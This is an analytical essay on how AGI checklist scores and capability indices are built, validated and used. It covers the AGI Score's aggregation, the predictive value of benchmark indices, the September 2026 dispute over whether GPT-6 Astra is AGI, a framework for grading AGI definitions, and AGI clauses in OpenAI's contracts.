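Part of the explanation is that Thompson counts the abilities of an average person, and by mid-2025 he considered language models good enough at most of what such a person does with words and numbers. When models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, he left the countdown at 94%. He said xAI's Grok 4 wouldn't move it either unless it had more of an average person's abilities, such as those a robot body would provide. He added three of the next four percentage points for robotics and one for Nested Learning.

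Scores also get compressed near the top of the scale, because a percentage can't pass 100 and someone who awards most of the points early has few left for later advances. In July 2025, Thompson's countdown had only five whole numbers left before 100%. After it reached 97% in January 2026, he listed five more robotics advances without changing the number.

We can also read the same history as nearly steady progress. The share remaining fell by three-quarters in the first year, from 24% to 6%, and by two-thirds in the second, from 6% to 2%. Measured in points, progress slowed from 18 points in the first year to 4 in the second. Neither reading is more correct, because a point on the countdown doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of anything.

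Thompson also has no published rule for awarding points. His first entry at 97% is an announcement that Google and Boston Dynamics aimed to put Google's AI models into humanoid robots. His entry at 98% is for a Google DeepMind system that controls a whole humanoid body but screwed in a light bulb in only 36% of attempts. He noted that this was still less reliable than an average person and left his furniture-assembly test open.

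In February 2025, he had written that the countdown would reach 100% as soon as models that handle several kinds of input were combined with humanoid bodies. Seventeen months later, a model of that kind was controlling a humanoid, and he added one point. He was probably right to be cautious, given the light bulbs, but a score isn't fixed in advance if the scorer can reconsider the criteria for 100% once a system meets them. The countdown was also a poor forecast. Its pace over the year to July 2025 implied that AGI would arrive that November.

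### When two percentages happen to agree

Fourati looked for outside evidence that his stricter total, the coherence score, is more accurate than an average. He points to ARC-AGI-2, the second edition of ARC Prize's puzzles, where GPT-5 scored about 18% in its "Pro" version and about 10% at its "High" setting. GPT-5's coherence score of 24% is much closer to those results than its average of 58%. For GPT-4, he uses another benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, on which it scored about 6%, compared with a coherence score of 7% and an average of 27%.

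The percentages are close, but they measure different things. An ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of puzzles a model solved, so it depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. If the designers had added easy puzzles until GPT-5 solved 58%, Fourati's reasoning would have supported the average.

It is also easy to find a benchmark score close to either total. GPT-5 scored 59.7% on MindCube, which is within 2 points of its average and a closer match than 18% is to 24%. By the same reasoning, the MindCube score would show that the average was right. Results can also vary widely on a single benchmark. ARC Prize lists twelve results for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, ranging from 17.5% to 99.9% across different effort settings and harnesses.

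Fourati's 24% isn't fixed either, because it depends heavily on the number he substitutes for zero. He also uses a different benchmark for each model, so he can't show that scores on any one benchmark rise with the coherence score.

Validating a total means checking whether it ranks many models correctly on a test that nobody used to choose the formula. The most informative pairs would be those that the two totals rank differently, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With several dozen such pairs and a new set of tasks, researchers could find out which total more often predicts which model scores higher.

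### Predictions from statistical indices

The evidence is better for scores calculated from large tables of results. In an early example, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto reduced the benchmark scores of public models to a few underlying dimensions, then used those dimensions to predict how stronger models would do on more complex tasks.

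*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers calculate the index without assuming that capability rises with date or training compute, so comparing it with either isn't circular.

The index and METR's horizons both show progress accelerating at around the same time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, growth in the best index score accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's horizons accelerated by 40% that October. Epoch AI considers the two results consistent, though the first acceleration is more than twice the size of the second.

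Predicting individual models' horizons has been harder. In December 2025, according to the news site Aigazine, Epoch AI used the index to predict METR horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The index accounted for 92% of the variation in horizons (R² = 0.92). METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, almost twice the prediction. The prediction was still within METR's 95% confidence interval, but that interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20, so even a poor prediction would be hard to refute.

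*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, applies the same idea to an index that Anthropic calculates with additional internal benchmarks. It predicts a horizon of 40.3 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, using a relationship with an R² above 0.99. METR found a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is consistent with this prediction but would also be consistent with a prediction of 17 hours. The post anticipated this problem, because very few of METR's tasks take people longer than 16 hours, so it also predicted an 80% horizon (the length of task the model completes four times out of five) of 5.5 hours. METR's tasks cover that range, which makes the second prediction a much better test.

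R² measures how well a line fits the models used to draw it, not how accurately it predicts the results of new ones. It will usually be high when two quantities both rise over time, and it can also be high because they come from the same data. For example, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* calculates a simple ability score for each model in METR's data and reproduces METR's horizons with an R² of 0.996. This helps explain what a horizon measures, but it does not predict any new results.

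Researchers have to hold some results back to test how well a score predicts. *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimates a detailed ability profile for each of 41 models from 90% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark, then predicts which of the remaining questions each model will get right. It reports accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a question the model got right received a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The average AUC on the paper's three benchmarks was between 0.80 and 0.89.

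Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote rubrics for rating questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as the logical reasoning or knowledge of social science they require, or their length. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, mostly on a scale from 0 to 5 or above. A tested model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

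Abilities and demands can then be compared directly. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail, because the question requires a 4 on the second scale and the system has a 2. For their main predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 models, using the questions' demand ratings and whether the model answered them correctly.

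The predictors were tested on questions from familiar tasks, then on entire held-out tasks, and finally on entire held-out benchmarks. The tests also measured calibration error, the typical gap between the predicted chance of success and the actual success rate.

| What the predictor had not seen | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
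| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

Prediction gets worse as the new questions become less like the old ones, but it stays well above chance. A language model trained to predict success from the text of each question did as well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. On new benchmarks, the predictor lost the most accuracy for reasoning models, which were the strongest in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge these models. The best model they tested was OpenAI's o1, so the problem is probably worse for 2026 models.

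*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) predicts how well models solve mathematics problems in a language left out of the calculation. Its predictions were more accurate for the average score in the new language, where they were off by 3.2 percentage points, than for the score of a particular model, where they were off by about 6. Some errors were much larger. For example, Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, while the prediction based on its size and the features of the language was 75%.

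### Why a checklist can't borrow this success

These results show that some capability scores predict performance on new tasks. The AGI Score differs from them in ways that matter for prediction.

Zhou and colleagues rate the abilities of models and the demands of questions on the same scales, so a model's profile gives a definite prediction for each new question. The AGI Score has no scale for the demands of questions, so we can't predict from GPT-5's 40% for visual processing whether it can read a particular floor plan.

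The statistical predictors also learn from thousands of answers which abilities matter for success. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weights in the AGI Score to reward breadth and did not fit them to an outcome. Zhou and colleagues found that 6 of their scales predicted almost as well as the full set. They also chose a taxonomy without working memory or processing speed, which they consider not very informative about AI systems. Those two abilities make up a fifth of the weight in the AGI Score.

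*Beyond Scores* and the study by Zhou and colleagues both predict how a model that has already been tested will do on further questions, not what future models will be able to do. Testing whether a rise from 57% to 70% would come before some new capability requires evidence from many models scored at different times.

Even if the AGI Score did predict later results, the particular abilities on its list might have little to do with it. Most benchmark scores rise and fall together, so almost any broad set of tests will predict performance on many others. The AGI Score would have to predict better than a total made only from mathematics, knowledge and reasoning to show that its list matters. Memory storage, rhythm and the other abilities would have to add information that ordinary benchmarks miss. Memory storage is the most promising of these, especially for predicting performance on work that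 lasts for weeks, but it can't help distinguish between models until some of them score above zero.

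## Judging a claim that rests on a checklist score

Two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the AGI Score's website listed no model later than GPT-5. The people who declared in September that AGI had arrived used other criteria or gave none.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era," according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). But *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

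OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tech Trenches' newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials didn't show how Astra met this definition. The materials also left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from 44 occupations. On Artificial Analysis' version of that test, Astra did worse than its predecessor. GDPval covers single tasks rather than whole jobs, so a poor result wouldn't settle whether Astra meets the definition, but it's the closest thing OpenAI has to a test of it.

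On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived", citing four years of progress in OpenAI's models, according to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Neither the pace of progress nor the amount of hardware measures what a model can do. Huang had made the same declaration once before that year, citing the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

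Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-authored the AGI Score, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester, a research and advisory company, describes the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It agrees with Huang's conclusion but not his reasoning, and it criticizes Marcus for turning to ten requirements from a bet he had made, several of which it considers closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

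ARC Prize, whose ARC-AGI-3 games Astra had almost completely solved, called the model meaningful progress but did not claim that it was AGI.

Economists have suggested looking at real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation). People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so rates should rise if investors expect AI to cause explosive growth. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this argument under a headline that the market "doesn't care". But interest rates are evidence of what investors expect, and a system could match people's abilities long before it changed the economy.

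| Who | Criterion for AGI | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | Personal judgment | The AGI era has begun |
| Huang | None stated | AGI |
| Forrester | Learning, collaboration and tool-building, at the first of four stages | AGI, but "barely competent" |
| ARC Prize | Ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Progress, but no claim of AGI |
| Marcus | Ten requirements from a bet | Huang's claim has no support |

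### What the two sides disagree about

In August 2025, a year before Astra, Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expected AGI to arrive in four stages: competent, independent, strategic and perhaps superintelligent.

The definition requires autonomy across domains, but a first-stage, "competent" AGI only has to work effectively within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system could therefore reach the first stage without being autonomous or general. Much of Forrester's verdict follows from its decision to call that stage AGI.

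Forrester's evidence also comes from more than one test setup. For tool-building, it cites the software libraries Astra wrote while playing ARC-AGI-3, alongside the model's 62.7% score. However, ARC Prize observed those libraries in a different harness, which gave Astra a place to run its own code. The libraries are still good evidence that Astra can build tools, but they didn't contribute to the 62.7% score.

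Forrester says Astra barely passes on learning, because it learns within a session but loses what it learned when the session ends. The first stage of collaboration requires a system to clarify goals through conversation, which Forrester says today's models do unreliably. It also requires carrying out related tasks over several days, and Forrester gives no example of Astra doing that.

ARC Prize drew a more cautious conclusion from a stronger result. With OpenAI's context-management features, Astra used 52% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median person. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. But its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize had also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that solving the games wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't raise its standard after seeing the score.

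ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the plain harness, which Astra hasn't done. But ARC Prize names no result that would be enough to show that a system is an AGI, so its definition is better for rejecting claims than for confirming them.

Forrester and ARC Prize cite the same scores, and each would probably reach the opposite verdict if it used the other's definition. People keep the skills they acquire, so a system that forgets everything after each session can't acquire skills as people do. Astra, as Forrester describes it, would therefore not meet ARC Prize's definition. ARC Prize's observations are evidence that Astra has two of the three abilities Forrester requires.

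Even people who agreed on a definition of AGI could disagree about whether Astra's skill at games carries over to work with unclear goals, how long it can work without supervision, and whether it could do most paid jobs. Researchers can test all three. For example, they could teach Astra an unfamiliar company's procedures on Monday and have it apply them in a new session on Friday. Everyone could accept the result, even if they still disagreed about whether to call the system AGI.

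### A framework for comparing definitions

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, from June 2026, offers a way to examine such disputes. Its framework, DAF-AGI, grades definitions of AGI rather than AI systems. An evaluator gives each definition a grade of low, partial or high on five criteria:

- **Testability:** competent evaluators could agree on whether a system meets the definition.
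- **Generality:** the definition requires breadth across domains fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for.
- **Autonomy:** the definition states whether a system must act on its own. Either answer is acceptable, but silence isn't.
- **Standard of comparison:** the definition specifies which people, or what other standard, a system must match.
- **Stability:** the definition keeps the same meaning over time, and changes don't apply to results that are already known.

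The evaluator then records who wrote the definition, who benefits from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who can change the rules. The evaluator does not combine the grades into a total, because that would hide the disagreements the framework should reveal.

The paper applies the criteria to five approaches. A sixth position, that no single definition is possible or even desirable, gets a low grade for testability and no others.

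| Approach | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Standard | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on many tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychometric tests (AGI Score) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new skills (ARC-AGI) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

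The psychometric approach ties for the best grades because it uses standardized tests, ten domains fixed in advance, and a comparison with well-educated adults. Its grade for autonomy is only partial because it doesn't specify whether answering prompts is enough.

The partial grade for stability matters more to anyone reading a total score. The domains are based on CHC theory, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes as discretionary the checklist makers' later choices about adaptation, memory and input formats, weighting and aggregation. Changing only the aggregation formula can cut GPT-5's total by more than half.

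The paper applies the framework to the argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The performance approach can support this conclusion if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough, but the psychometric approach can't, because it requires the system to match the adult across the whole profile. People who make this argument therefore use a demanding standard, the well-educated adult, but apply it only to tasks they choose.

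The evidence for that example comes from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry solved only 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. Astra's results have made this part of the case for doubt out of date, but the diagnosis still applies to the September claims. Huang gave no definition to check the claim against. Forrester did better by writing its criteria before seeing the results, but it set no precise tests and graded the results itself.

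Nearly everyone in the dispute also had an interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips, OpenAI sells the model, and Forrester ended its post by inviting clients to book an advisory session. The framework records such interests without treating them as proof that a claim is false. This is right, because a company's sales don't change what its model can do.

### Does the framework avoid its own problem?

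The framework is itself a list of graded criteria, and one person chose both the criteria and the grades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* acknowledges this objection and responds that the framework does not declare any system to be AGI, that it aims for openness rather than neutrality, and that rejecting every standard with a human author would leave no standards. It also discloses that its author would benefit professionally if institutions adopted its conclusions.

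The last two replies are good. The first is weaker, because a framework can bias readers toward a verdict without stating one. The performance approach, which most easily supports a claim that AGI has arrived, gets four low grades out of five, so someone who accepts those grades will be more skeptical of such claims.

Two of the AGI Score's grades also look too generous. Under the framework's rule, a definition gets only a partial grade for testability if it leaves an important boundary unclear. The AGI Score does this in its hallucination item, which doesn't specify how to count declined questions. The score's standard of comparison also varies from item to item.

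If both grades fell to partial, the AGI Score would no longer tie for first. It would match Levels of AGI on four criteria and do worse on autonomy. A second evaluator could easily reach this result, and the paper acknowledges that no one has tested whether independent evaluators would agree.

The choice of criteria also depends on the purpose. The framework is for settling public claims, so it favors definitions that give clear and stable verdicts. Someone designing an early warning system might prefer a vaguer definition that errs toward too many alarms. The framework still requires discretionary choices, but it states them openly so that readers can argue about them. It has no weights to dispute because it doesn't add the results into a total.

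### When a declaration has consequences

For several years, the meaning of AGI affected a multibillion-dollar contract. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to pay for computing power. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the contract's AGI clause from that year on. OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would decide too early.

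According to press reports that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement added a financial test. OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test is easier to audit than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure general intelligence, because a company could earn that much from a narrow system or lose money on a general one.

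In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts, rather than OpenAI, would make the final decision by verifying the declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, according to Microsoft (2025). Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first.

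That arrangement lasted six months. Under terms Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive.

Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. Tech Trenches notes that Brockman told reporters in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". Those payments no longer depend on anyone deciding whether Astra is AGI. It's less clear what happened to the panel, since the April announcement doesn't mention it or the research rights.

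Amazon's agreement with OpenAI may contain another trigger. *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* (Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes) reported that part of the investment could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. The filings confirm that a public offering can force Amazon to invest more. They also include a second milestone, but its definition is redacted, according to GeekWire. Readers can't tell from the filings whether that milestone is AGI or who decides when OpenAI has reached it.

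Company safety policies usually rely on narrower thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy restrict a model when it reaches particular dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, with advice from an internal safety group. Anthropic also decides for itself, though it has said it wants independent external review. These thresholds are better suited to safety than an AGI declaration, because a model with no long-term memory could still help someone carry out a cyberattack.

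Governments had little say over Astra's release. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that review before release is voluntary in the United States and that Europe has no such check.

A contract or law could use a checklist total as its trigger, but it would have to specify the version of the checklist, the graders and the harness before anyone ran the tests. It would also need a rule for counting declined questions. If a payment depended on a score of 95%, a disagreement about how to count them could decide who got the money.

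### Questions to ask about a published score

Readers can ask much the same questions about any total. The table answers them for GPT-5's AGI Score of 57%.

| Question | Answer for the AGI Score |
|---|---|
| Which versions of the checklist and the model does the score describe? | The October 2025 checklist and GPT-5 in "Auto" mode. The first version of the paper gave 58%. |
| Who graded the model, and can anyone else check? | The checklist's makers. Outsiders can repeat most of the procedure, but some of the puzzles are private and there is no outside verification or appeal. |
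| What harness and tools did the model have? | The rules turn off external tools for memory storage and hallucination but allow search for current affairs. They don't settle whether a product's built-in notes count as external. |
| Which items scored zero? | 18 of the 47, including hallucination, adaptation and everything in long-term memory storage. |
| How far does the total move under other choices? | From 52% to 63% if one domain is missing, and from 30% to 84% with only five of the ten. |
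| Has the score predicted later results? | Nobody has scored enough models to find out. |
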